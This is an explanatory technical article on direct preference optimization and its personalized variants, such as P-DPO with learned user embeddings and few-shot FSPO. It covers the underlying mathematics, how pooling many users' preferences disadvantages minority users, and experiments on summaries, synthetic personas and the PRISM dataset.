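# Fitting a language model to each user's preferences without a separate reward model

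## What is direct preference optimization, and why does the ordinary kind ignore individual users?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a large language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a shorter alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used on the model behind the first ChatGPT. In their ordinary form, both methods pool the choices of many people and produce one model for everybody. Researchers have since adapted DPO to fit a model to a single user's choices, so that someone who likes short answers, for example, gets them.

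A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The model is called a policy, and training it on preferences moves probability from some responses to others.

### Preference pairs and the reward-model route

The training data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one a person preferred. In a simple example from *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the prompt asks for a drink suggestion, one response suggests coffee, the other suggests tea, and a labeller picks one.

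A label like this contains no score. To get one, RLHF and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It posits that each response has a reward r(x,y), a single number, and that the probability of a person choosing one response over another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

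When two responses have the same reward, the person is equally likely to pick either. When the rewards differ by 0.85, the person picks the higher-reward one about 70% of the time, and when they differ by 3, about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, which makes DPO possible.

RLHF uses the model in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example responses, which gives the reference policy, π_ref. They then train a second network, the reward model, to output a number for each response, by minimizing −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the preference pairs, where y_w is the response that the labeller chose and y_l the one that the labeller rejected. Finally they use reinforcement learning to find a policy that scores well under the reward model without straying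 too far from the reference policy:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from π. It measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy, and β sets its weight. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small β lets the reward dominate. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for text like its training data, and because a policy that maximizes reward alone tends to settle on a single high-scoring answer. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a case where 51% of labellers prefer one response and 49% prefer the other. A reward model that captures this split perfectly scores the first response slightly higher, so a policy that maximizes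 reward with no penalty outputs that response every time.

Reinforcement learning is the laborious step because the policy has to generate new responses throughout training and the reward model has to score them. The process is also often unstable.

### How DPO folds the reward into the policy

DPO skips that loop because the penalized objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best policy is

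$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words: take the reference policy's probability for each response, multiply it by an exponential of the reward, and rescale. To check that this is optimal, solve the formula for r and put the result back into the objective. The objective turns into β·log Z(x) − β·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So nothing beats π = π*.

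The formula is hard to use in the forward direction, since Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

The awkward term β·log Z(x) is the same for every response to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, so the term cancels, and the probability that a person prefers y_w to y_l becomes a function of two policies and nothing else. What remains is to pick the policy π_θ (θ stands for the trainable weights) that makes the recorded choices most likely. Write s(y) for β·log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The loss to minimize, averaged over the preference pairs, is then

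$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Direct preference optimization uses an ordinary classification loss. For each pair, training computes the probabilities of two fixed responses under the policy and under a frozen reference policy, so the policy never has to generate text. Each gradient step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly have the most effect, and pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

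DPO trains no separate reward model, but the policy it trains defines an implicit reward, s(y) = β·log(π_θ/π_ref). Rafailov and colleagues write that the policy network "represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward". They prove that this form can express any Bradley–Terry reward, up to a per-prompt constant that does not affect comparisons between responses, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability. One can therefore predict which of two unseen responses people will choose by comparing their implicit rewards under a DPO-trained policy. The prediction is less reliable for unusual text. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical review, notes that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference policy's probability is small, and undefined where it is zero.

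It follows that DPO also inherits whatever a reward model assumes about the people behind the labels.

### What happens when users are pooled

The biggest of those assumptions is that every user has the same probability of preferring y_1 to y_2, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) call preference uniformity in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. The assumption is implicit in DPO because the loss doesn't include the identity of the person who chose.

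Suppose many people have compared responses A and B to the same prompt, and a share p of them chose A. If d is A's implicit reward minus B's, the total loss on this pair is proportional to −p·log σ(d) − (1−p)·log(1−σ(d)), which is smallest when σ(d) = p. The fitted probability of preferring A is therefore the share of people who chose it. Li and colleagues prove this for both explicit reward models and DPO, and describe the result as majority voting.

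That description is slightly loose. A 70/30 split gives a reward gap of log(7/3), about 0.85, so the reward still reflects the minority's preference. That preference disappears when the reward becomes a policy, and how completely depends on β. Under the optimal policy, the odds of A against B are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(d/β). If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the trained policy's odds are (7/3) raised to the power 1/β. The table shows the results for the four values of β that Rafailov and colleagues tried in one of their experiments, on the sentiment of film reviews.

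| β | Odds of A to B in the trained policy | How often the policy outputs B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.18 to 1 | 46% of the time |
| 1 | 7 to 3 | 30% of the time |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 to 1 | once in about 4,800 responses |
| 0.05 | about 23 million to 1 | practically never |

The policy reproduces the vote only at β = 1. At β = 0.1 the odds are (7/3)^10, so three users in ten will almost never see the response they prefer. This happens because β times a difference of log-ratios has to equal 0.85 in the implicit reward, so if β is ten times smaller, the log-ratios have to differ ten times as much. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse and stress that it occurs even if the reward model represents the labellers perfectly, so more data or a better reward model would not prevent it. They add that a learned reward is rarely perfect, and that tuning β can then partly correct its scale.

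The equal starting odds in this example are idealized. When Xiao and colleagues generated two random responses per prompt and compared their probabilities under a reference model built on Llama-2-7B, the model very often gave nearly all the probability to one response. They suspect this is due to response length, because a longer text's probability is the product of more token probabilities and so is much smaller. A lopsided reference policy can outweigh the majority's preference. If it favours B by nine to one, then at β = 1 a 70% vote for A produces a policy that outputs A only about 21% of the time.

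The voting result also applies imperfectly to real data, because it assumes repeated votes on the same pair and most preference datasets have one label for most pairs. With a single vote, the formula returns 100% for the response the voter chose. Any averaging then has to happen across similar prompts, through shared weights, and in that case the theory is only a guide to what a trained network will do.

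Xiao and colleagues propose a modified penalty that makes the policy match the vote. This is a sensible goal for a model that is supposed to reflect a population, but it does little for individual users. Suppose that in the 70/30 case each user's preference never changes. A policy that outputs A 70% of the time gives users what they want in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of conversations, while the collapsed policy, which always outputs A, does so in 70%. Varying the output doesn't help users if the variation is unrelated to who they are, and no choice of β gets past 70% as long as the policy has no information about who is asking.

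Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pooled choices ranks responses by Borda count, which is not the same as majority vote when there are more than two candidate responses. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to DPO's implicit reward and derived some odd consequences.

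One of their examples has three equally common types of user and three lengths of summary. The first type strongly favours long summaries, the second strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mild preference for medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Short and long have the highest average reward, at 4/3 each, but DPO ranks medium first, even though no type strongly wants it. The margin is thin (medium beats either rival in about 50.3% of comparisons), but even infinite data would not correct the ordering. In another of their examples, the top-ranked response changes when one alternative's share of the dataset goes from 2% to 4%, although nobody's preferences have changed. They found a similar discrepancy in survey answers from 5,101 Americans about buying an electric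 car. The option with the highest Borda count was only the second or third choice of Republicans, Democrats and the unaffiliated.

### Who loses, and how much

Li and colleagues show that, when two groups differ, the pooled estimate is always further from the smaller group's true preference than from the larger group's. If 70% of users always choose A and 30% always choose B, the fitted probability of choosing A is 0.7, which is off by 0.3 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. At 90/10 the errors are 0.1 and 0.9. To test this in a trained model, they took ten annotators from a dataset of Reddit post summaries and relabelled the data so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Ordinary DPO produced a model that wrote longer summaries than its reference policy for everyone.

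The simulated split is cleaner than real differences between people, so evidence from real annotators is more useful, though there is less of it. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a one-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO training, on two datasets that record annotators' education. Groups with few annotators tended to have lower preference margins, which roughly means that the model favoured their chosen responses less strongly. The overall average hid this because those groups contributed few comparisons.

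A preference pair also doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most of them don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so training removes the information. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but low-income students may lose their way of paying for college.

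It is also common to be in the minority on at least one preference. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, starts with a 60/40 split over direct or caveated answers and notes that a person can be outvoted on formality, level of detail and style all at once. If those three preferences each split 60/40 and were independent, only 0.6³, or about 22%, of users would be in the majority on all three. The other 78% would get something they did not want in at least one respect.

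Pooling users' preferences is a problem for matters of taste, where two users can disagree and both be right. For factual accuracy and safety, Li and colleagues think uniformity is reasonable. Rafailov and colleagues note that if half the population believes a misconception, we would not want the model to assert it half the time.

### Where the user can enter

In theory, the fix is to give each user u their own reward, r(x,y;u). If each user chooses according to Bradley–Terry with that reward, the derivation works as before for each user, and the loss is the same except that π_θ(y|x) becomes π_θ(y|x,u), a policy that depends on the user. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review that treats preference training as a kind of voting, describes this step as a move from a single-winner election to a personalized system. A small β now does less damage, because it sharpens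 the policy toward that user's own favourite rather than somebody else's. But with a small β, a user who picks A only 70% of the time will still get A nearly always.

The data have to change too, since every pair needs a record of who made the choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous pairs are not enough to recover even the average reward across types. But they also derive an improved DPO loss that needs only pairs of labels known to come from the same person, without a name or profile.

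Researchers have added the user, u, to language models in three ways. Li and colleagues learn an embedding for each user, a short sequence of vectors that the model receives before the prompt. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, put some of the user's past choices into the context as text, so every user shares the same weights and a new user needs no training run. The third way is to change the weights themselves, with a small adapter for each user. The embedding and the adapter both use techniques that engineers developed for adapting models to tasks.

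A user embedding is a soft prompt trained for one user instead of one task. A language model first converts each token (a word or piece of a word) of its input into a vector, and an ordinary prompt can only use the vectors that correspond to existing tokens. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced prompt tuning, in which the developer places a few extra vectors, the soft prompt, in front of the input and adjusts their values by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. These vectors need not match any word. A soft prompt can be very small. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to such methods, the performance of the language model T5-large stopped improving at 20 vectors, which is about 20,000 numbers or 0.002% of the model. According to the same guide, the extra vectors add some computation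 to every response, and prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning only at around ten billion parameters.

The adapters discussed here use low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. Most of a language model's parameters are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA and training adjusts only B and A. If W₀ has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B has n_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n_in columns, where the rank r is a small number that the developer picks. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 trainable numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million, or 256 times fewer. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning.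 It also reports no slowdown when the model generates text, because BA has the same shape as W₀ and a developer can add the two together once before running the model. A developer can also keep B and A separate, so that one base model can carry a different adapter for each user.

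## How can one policy learn an embedding for each known user?

Li and colleagues' Personalized DPO (P-DPO) learns all the user embeddings while training the language model on every user's preference pairs. Training adjusts the embeddings together with a single LoRA adapter that all users share, so only the embedding differs from user to user in the finished model.

### The user model

The user model produces the vectors and has an explicit and an implicit part. The explicit part handles text about the user, such as a self-description or an age and occupation, which enters the model like any other text. The implicit part is for tastes that people show in their choices but never write down. Its only input is a number that identifies the user, which it uses to look up vectors in a table learned by gradient descent. P-DPO joins the two sets of vectors and places them before the prompt. In Li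 and colleagues' main experiment on summaries, the implicit part produces ten vectors, which take up as much room as ten tokens of text. Unknown users all share the number 0.

The layout of the embedding table depends on how similar users are expected to be. The simplest layout gives every user the same embedding, which assumes, as ordinary DPO does, that all users have the same preferences. If that embedding is empty and the loss drops its user-specific part, P-DPO becomes ordinary DPO.

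Li and colleagues call their second layout individualized. User i gets

$$e_i = e_0 + o_i$$

where e_0 is common to all users and o_i is a personal offset. They think of e_0 as covering what most people agree on, such as factuality and safety. Beyond that, this layout assumes no resemblance at all. Two users with identical tastes each need their own offset, which training has to work out from each one's own choices. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, ten vectors come to 40,960 numbers per person.

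The cluster-based layout is much more economical with personal numbers:

$$e_i = V \cdot w_i$$

Here V is a bank of K embeddings that all users share, and w_i is a list of K weights for user i. This assumes that each user's preferences can be represented as a blend of the same K embeddings, so the model can't capture preferences that no blend fits. With K = 10, the parameters specific to each user shrink from 40,960 numbers to ten, and every user's choices help train the shared bank. The name comes from the special case in which each user has a weight of one on a single embedding and zero on the rest, which divides users into K groups. Training doesn't force this, and users generally get mixtures.

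### The loss, and one training step

Write s_u(y) for the implicit reward of response y when the policy receives user u's embedding, that is, β·log(π_θ(y|x,u)/π_ref(y|x)). The reference policy in the denominator never receives a learned embedding. For a pair in which user i chose y_w over y_l, let m(u) = s_u(y_w) − s_u(y_l) be the margin by which the policy favours the chosen response. The P-DPO loss is then

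$$-\,\alpha\,\log\sigma\big(m(i)\big)\;-\;(1-\alpha)\,\log\sigma\big(m(0)\big)$$

The part with weight α is the DPO loss when the policy is given the user's number. The part with weight 1 − α is the DPO loss on the same pair with that number set to 0, as if an unknown user had made the choice. Any text about the user stays in both parts. Li and colleagues usually set α to 0.5.

Suppose that annotator 8 has compared two summaries of a Reddit post and picked the short one. One training step goes like this:

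1. The program looks up o_8, adds e_0, and places the ten resulting vectors before the post.
2. It runs the policy on that input with the short summary and again with the long one, and sums the log-probabilities of each summary's tokens.
3. It does the same with the frozen reference policy, without the ten vectors. Subtracting gives m(8).
4. It repeats step 2 with e_0 alone in front of the post, which gives m(0).
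5. It computes the loss and its gradient, and updates the shared adapter, e_0 and o_8. The other annotators' offsets stay as they were.

That makes six passes through a model, against four in ordinary DPO.

Suppose the policy already fits annotator 8's preferences fairly well, with m(8) = 2, and most other annotators like long summaries, so that m(0) = −0.85. At α = 0.5 the loss is about 0.67. The gradient of −log σ(m) has size 1 − σ(m), so after weighting by 0.5, the user-specific term has a gradient of size 0.06 and the generic term 0.35. This pair therefore mostly changes the policy's behaviour towards unknown users, moving it towards short summaries. Pairs from annotators who like long summaries move it the other way. The two effects balance where the policy's prediction for an unknown user equals the share of people who chose each response, as in ordinary DPO.

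In the individualized layout, the user-specific part of the loss depends only on the sum e_0 + o_i, so adding any vector to e_0 and subtracting it from every offset would leave that part unchanged. With α = 1, the loss therefore wouldn't determine e_0 on its own, and the policy would never receive e_0 alone in training. The generic part trains the policy on e_0 alone for every pair. This gives new users a usable policy, but it is the pooled one, with the faults described earlier. P-DPO personalizes only for people whose choices were in the training data.

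### Ten annotators who like summaries long or short

Li and colleagues' cleanest test uses the Reddit summaries relabelled by length, with seven annotators in the majority and three in the minority. The base model was a six-billion-parameter version of GPT-J that could already write summaries. The ten annotators supplied 23,299 training pairs, or about 2,300 each. Li and colleagues measured how often the trained policy's implicit reward was higher for the summary that an annotator would choose. Random guessing scores 50%.

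| Training method | All ten (%) | Seven who like long (%) | Three who like short (%) | Unseen annotators (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 58.9 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 55.4 |
| P-DPO, e_0 + o_i | 91.0 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 55.3 |
| The same with α = 1 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 54.9 |
| The same with one vector instead of ten | 88.8 | 85.9 | 94.2 | 54.9 |
| The same without e_0 | 88.9 | 87.1 | 92.0 | 54.8 |
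| P-DPO, five clusters | 91.1 | 89.2 | 94.8 | 54.6 |
| P-DPO, two clusters | 72.8 | 82.3 | 51.2 | 55.0 |

Ordinary DPO gets the minority's choices wrong three times out of four. It also predicts the majority's choices less well than P-DPO does, because the minority's pairs dilute the signal. P-DPO gets both groups' choices right about nine times out of ten. Its advantage held with 40 annotators, where it scored 93% and ordinary DPO scored 55%.

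For unseen annotators, P-DPO is no better than ordinary DPO, as expected from the argument about e_0, and both do rather poorly. About 64% of the unseen annotators' test pairs came from people who like long summaries, so always choosing the longer text would score about 64%, well above any model in the table.

Despite its high accuracy, the P-DPO model generated empty summaries for the three simulated annotators who prefer short ones. Their labels always favored the shorter text, whatever it contained, so an empty output fit them best. The simulation is partly to blame, since a real person who likes brevity still wants a summary. But the accuracy measure also only tests how the policy ranks existing summaries, so a policy can score 94% and still write something useless.

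The ablations (runs that change one ingredient at a time) mostly show that the method still works well when its parts are changed. One vector per user does nearly as well as ten, though two preferences that differ only in response length are easy to encode. Dropping e_0 lowers accuracy by about two points and slows learning. Setting α to 1 raises accuracy for known users by about 2.5 points and lowers final accuracy on unseen annotators by only half a point. However, Li and colleagues saw accuracy on unseen annotators fluctuate wildly during training, so the final figure would depend on when training stopped.

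The number of clusters matters most. The two-cluster model performed at chance for the minority, with large differences between its three members. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of five clusters to greater flexibility. But two shared embeddings, one for "long" and one for "short", should be enough for the dataset's two kinds of annotator, so training seems to have failed to find them. A developer who knows roughly how many kinds of user there are should probably still choose more clusters than that.

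In an earlier version of their paper, Li and colleagues trained on the same ten annotators' actual choices, without the relabelling, and the effect nearly disappeared. Ordinary DPO predicted 60.5% of the annotators' choices and P-DPO with offsets predicted 61.3%. With almost 5,000 test pairs, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.7 points. P-DPO also gained one point on unseen annotators, for whom it had no personal offset, so it isn't clear that the offsets contributed anything. With α = 1, P-DPO scored 60.1% on the known annotators, slightly worse than ordinary DPO, so on real choices the generic part of the loss helped known users too. Li and colleagues regard that part as a regularizer that keeps the user model from overfitting to individuals.

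Besides having different labels, the earlier version used one vector per user, a learning rate 50 times lower, and one pass through the data instead of two. The lower learning rate and single pass may have kept the offsets small. These annotators may also have had few consistent disagreements, since they were all judging summaries of the same kind of post, presumably by similar standards.

### Six users with opposite instructions

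The second dataset has more varied tastes, though still artificial ones. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, wrote six one-sentence preferences in three opposed pairs. The pairs contrast answers that an elementary school student can follow with answers that only a PhD student in the field would understand, concise answers with very informative ones, and friendly, funny answers with unfriendly ones. For each of 10,000 prompts from an instruction dataset, they generated two answers under a given preference and had GPT-4 pick the one that fitted it better.

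They built this data for a method that uses a reward model. It trains one policy per preference by reinforcement learning, then averages the weights of the policies that suit a given user. Li and colleagues reused the data by treating each preference as a user. This gave them six users with 8,239 to 9,356 comparisons each, and they used most of the comparisons to train Tulu, a seven-billion-parameter model.

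The candidates make this a subtler test than it looks. Jang and colleagues included the preference in the prompt when they generated both answers, so a typical pair for the "elementary school" user has two simple answers, one of them simpler. The pairs rarely set a simple answer against a technical one. The P-DPO policy has to work out from such comparisons, and from a user number, which direction each user leans in. (The two papers also disagree about which model wrote the candidates. Jang and colleagues name the 30-billion-parameter Tulu and Li and colleagues the seven-billion one.)

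Li and colleagues compared P-DPO with ordinary DPO and with a model that had the preference written into its prompt, using GPT-4 as the judge. They concluded overall that P-DPO's responses matched individual preferences better than those of non-personalized models. P-DPO should at least beat ordinary DPO, because a policy without user information can't be friendly to some users and unfriendly to others. The prompted model is a harder baseline in principle, because its prompt stated the preference while P-DPO had only the user's number. How much harder depends on how well the model follows such instructions, and the original Tulu followed them only moderately. In Jang and colleagues' tests, which combined three preferences at a time, Tulu with the preferences in its prompt beat Tulu without them in only 54% of GPT-4's verdicts and 53% of human raters' verdicts.

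Two features of the set-up limit what its win rates can show. Li and colleagues reused the evaluation code for Jang and colleagues' test set, which contains only 50 prompts, so a single user's win rate has a standard error of about seven points. The users' preferences can also be stated in one sentence, so there is little need for a learned embedding, which is supposed to capture what people can't easily put into words.

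### Real conversations: PRISM

Testing this approach requires a record of real people's choices with a stable identifier for each person, which few public datasets have. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such a record at the end of 2023 from 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background and wrote short descriptions of their values and of how an AI model should behave. They then talked with language models, sometimes on any subject they liked and sometimes about their values or something controversial where they lived.

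A participant typed an opening message and got up to four answers from different models in a pool of 21. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at every later turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings, or about five conversations and 46 ratings per person. The participants all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated. The models were instructed to keep answers to 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. Later turns are less informative than opening ones because both answers come from the same model and get similar scores.

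Li and colleagues turned PRISM into 6,431 training samples and 3,982 test samples, and kept some participants out of the training data entirely. Both P-DPO and ordinary DPO received the text about each user, so comparing them isolates what the learned embedding adds to a written profile. GPT-4o judged the results by role-playing each participant and picking the response that person would prefer. Its prompt contained the person's demographic details, self-description, stated reasons for earlier choices and examples of those choices.

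The main results table for PRISM is based on only 76 samples from 20 users, far fewer than the size of the dataset suggests. The model had never seen ten of those users, so for them P-DPO had only the generic embedding and the text. Ordinary DPO won 32 of the 76 comparisons (42.11%) against the responses that participants had originally chosen. With so few comparisons, a win rate has to be above roughly 61% or below 39% before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and that treats the samples as independent although each user supplied several. The table therefore doesn't show whether ordinary DPO was worse than the original responses. The cluster-based P-DPO model performed best, but its result is also uncertain because the sample is so small.

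A conversation that Li and colleagues selected shows how hard it is to judge personalized responses. The user had asked for an AI that is friendly and a good listener, then wrote, "Drinking alcohol is not a sin." Ordinary DPO's response reflected the profile's request for friendliness but went off topic, suggesting word games and creative writing. P-DPO's response acknowledged the opinion and asked the user to say more about it, which Li and colleagues consider clearly the best match to the user's expectations. But the user had chosen a different response, a short reminder to drink responsibly that Li and colleagues call preachy. Someone judging by what the user wrote could therefore disagree with someone judging by which response the user chose.

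Li and colleagues also ran P-DPO for 70 users with only the implicit part of the user model, so the learned vectors were the language model's only information about each user. A later team tested the same setup on the people themselves.

### What the participants thought

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back two years later, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. One of the researchers, Liu Leqi, had also worked on P-DPO. The team trained P-DPO on PRISM using Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, ten clusters, ten vectors per user and α = 0.5. They compared it with the original Llama model, the same model after ordinary DPO on the pooled PRISM data, and Llama with information about the user in its prompt. Each participant talked to all four models side by side, without knowing which was which, about four kinds of subject, including emotional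 wellbeing, which was not in the original data.

After the opening message, participants preferred P-DPO's answer in 31.8% of trials, ordinary DPO's in 28.5%, the base model's in 22.0% and the prompted model's in 17.7%. The gap between the two DPO models was borderline significant at that point, but not after participants had finished their conversations and ranked the models. On a 0 to 100 rating scale, P-DPO scored 5.8 points above the base model and ordinary DPO scored 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of P-DPO's gain therefore came from training on other people's preferences as well as the user's own, and the other 1.5 points came from the personal embedding. Participants would have paid 43 cents more per week for P-DPO than for the base model, and 33 cents more for ordinary DPO.

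Answer length explains part of the results, because people tended to pick longer answers and the two DPO models' first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, P-DPO kept a significant lead over the base model on all their main measures, while ordinary DPO's lead shrank more. This is some evidence that the embeddings carried personal information beyond a taste for longer text.

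The experiment also compared explicit and implicit user information. Llama got an average rating of 52 when its prompt included the user's demographic details, and 59 when it included a profile that GPT-4o had written from the user's past conversations. P-DPO got 65 with ten learned vectors and no text about the user. The prompted models wrote the shortest answers, which accounts for much of their disadvantage, and the team warns that larger models probably make better use of a written profile.

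Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal part of the gain was so small because people's preferences have more in common than one might expect. They also point out that a pooled model can personalize somewhat without knowing who is asking. If people who ask about a certain subject tend to like a certain kind of answer, ordinary DPO can learn that from the prompts alone, and returning participants may well have brought up the same subjects as before. The amount of data may matter too, since each relabelled annotator had made more than 2,000 choices that followed a perfectly consistent rule, whereas a PRISM participant had rated a few dozen answers on whatever came to mind. A change of taste over the two years is an unlikely reason, since 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about the AI behaviour they wanted still held.

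## How can one policy adapt to a new user from a few comparisons?

P-DPO's table of embeddings has no row for someone who wasn't in the training data, so a new user gets the pooled policy. A developer could add a row and fit it to the new user's choices by gradient descent. But the row would contain ten vectors of 4,096 entries each, and with only ten or so choices to fit, it would probably overfit them and generalize poorly to other prompts.

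*Premier* (2026), a method for personalizing text-to-image models, reduces this problem by building a new user's embedding as a weighted mix of known users' embeddings and training only the weights. With P-DPO's cluster-based layout, a developer could similarly freeze the shared bank V and fit only the new user's ten weights. Both approaches still require a short training run for each new user.

Alternatively, the developer can do all the training before the new user arrives. They train one policy on many users, and each training example includes a few of the user's other choices as input. At run time, the policy receives the new user's choices in the same form and adjusts its output without changing its weights. This is a kind of meta-learning, in which a model trains on many small tasks, here one per user, so that it can handle a new task from a few examples.

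### Putting the choices in the prompt

Few-shot preference optimization (FSPO), the method of Singh and colleagues, supplies the user's choices as text. The training data must record who made each choice, but need nothing else about the person. One training step goes like this:

1. The program picks a user at random.
2. It draws N of that user's labelled pairs (four or eight in the experiments) and writes them into the prompt, with each question, its two responses and the user's preference.
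3. It draws another pair from the same user and adds only the question to the prompt.
4. It computes how probable the policy and the reference policy each make the two responses to that question, and from these the DPO loss or a similar one.
5. It updates the policy's weights.

The next time training comes to this user, it draws a different set of examples.

Using the examples lowers the loss only if users disagree. Suppose two users have compared the same responses A and B, and one chose A and the other B. Without the examples, the policy can do no better than an implicit reward margin of zero between A and B. With them, it can lower its loss on both users, because the examples are the only part of the input that differs. If every user had chosen A, the examples would not help.

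### The IPO loss

The DPO loss, −log σ(m), keeps falling as the margin m grows. If a user always labels a pair the same way, the best margin is infinite, and nothing in the loss stops the policy from pushing the two responses further and further apart. Singh and colleagues got their best results with a different loss, IPO, which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023. With D for the N labelled pairs in the prompt, the IPO loss on the held-out pair is

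$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x,D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x,D)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Each logarithm measures how much training has raised a response's log-probability. The loss is zero when the chosen response's log-probability has risen by exactly 1/(2β) more than the rejected one's, and it increases if the gap grows beyond that.

The margin m in implicit reward is β times the difference between the two logarithms, so the loss equals (m − ½)²/β². The target margin is therefore always ½, and β sets how much the probabilities must change to reach it. Singh and colleagues recommend β = 0.005, which makes the target gap 100. Spread over two whole responses of about 330 tokens each, that gap is about 0.15 per token, or a change of roughly 15% in each token's probability.

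The two losses also handle disagreement differently. Under DPO, a 70% vote for A gave a best margin of 0.85. Under IPO, the best margin is p − ½, where p is A's share of the votes, so a 70% vote gives 0.2 and a unanimous vote gives 0.5. One person's choices are more consistent than a crowd's, so conditioning on the user should produce many near-unanimous cases, and IPO's finite target seems a sensible precaution. In practice, the choice of loss made little difference. FSPO's win rate on its largest test was 82.6% with IPO and 81.3% with DPO.

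### Writing a description of the user first

FSPO has an optional step called user description rationalization (RAT), in which the policy first writes a description of the user based on the labelled pairs. It then answers the question with both the pairs and the description in its context. To train this step, Singh and colleagues sample descriptions from the policy and apply the preference loss. The description closer in meaning to the user's true description is the chosen response, and a more distant one is the rejected response. This requires a true description of every training user, which is easy to get only if the users are invented.

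Singh and colleagues give one example. The true user is a 53-year-old North American woman who writes a travel blog, likes spontaneous adventures and dark humour, and values long-term financial security. The policy's description of her mentions neither her age nor the blog, which the labelled pairs may not have revealed. It describes someone who values human connection, nature and personal growth above technology and material wealth. Some of that fits, but the part about wealth fits poorly with her wish for financial security. When she asks about volunteering, the policy suggests community gardens, conservation work and animal shelters, which are reasonable for her but would suit many other people.

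### Inventing the users

Singh and colleagues found no public dataset of real preferences that they considered good enough for this kind of training, so they used language models to generate more than a million choices. Their main dataset, Roleplay, has 1,500 personas, with 30 built from each combination of age, gender and part of the world. GPT-4o wrote both general questions and questions suited to a particular group, such as one about retirement.

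The candidate responses have to differ enough for the personas to disagree about which is better. Sampling from one model produces near-duplicates, even at a high temperature (a setting that makes output more random). Singh and colleagues instead had a model list several viewpoints on each question and then write one response from each. For a question about learning to cook, one response recommends YouTube videos, another a recipe book and a third a cooking class. Combining this method with sampling from several models lowered the average similarity between responses from 0.94 to 0.71, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

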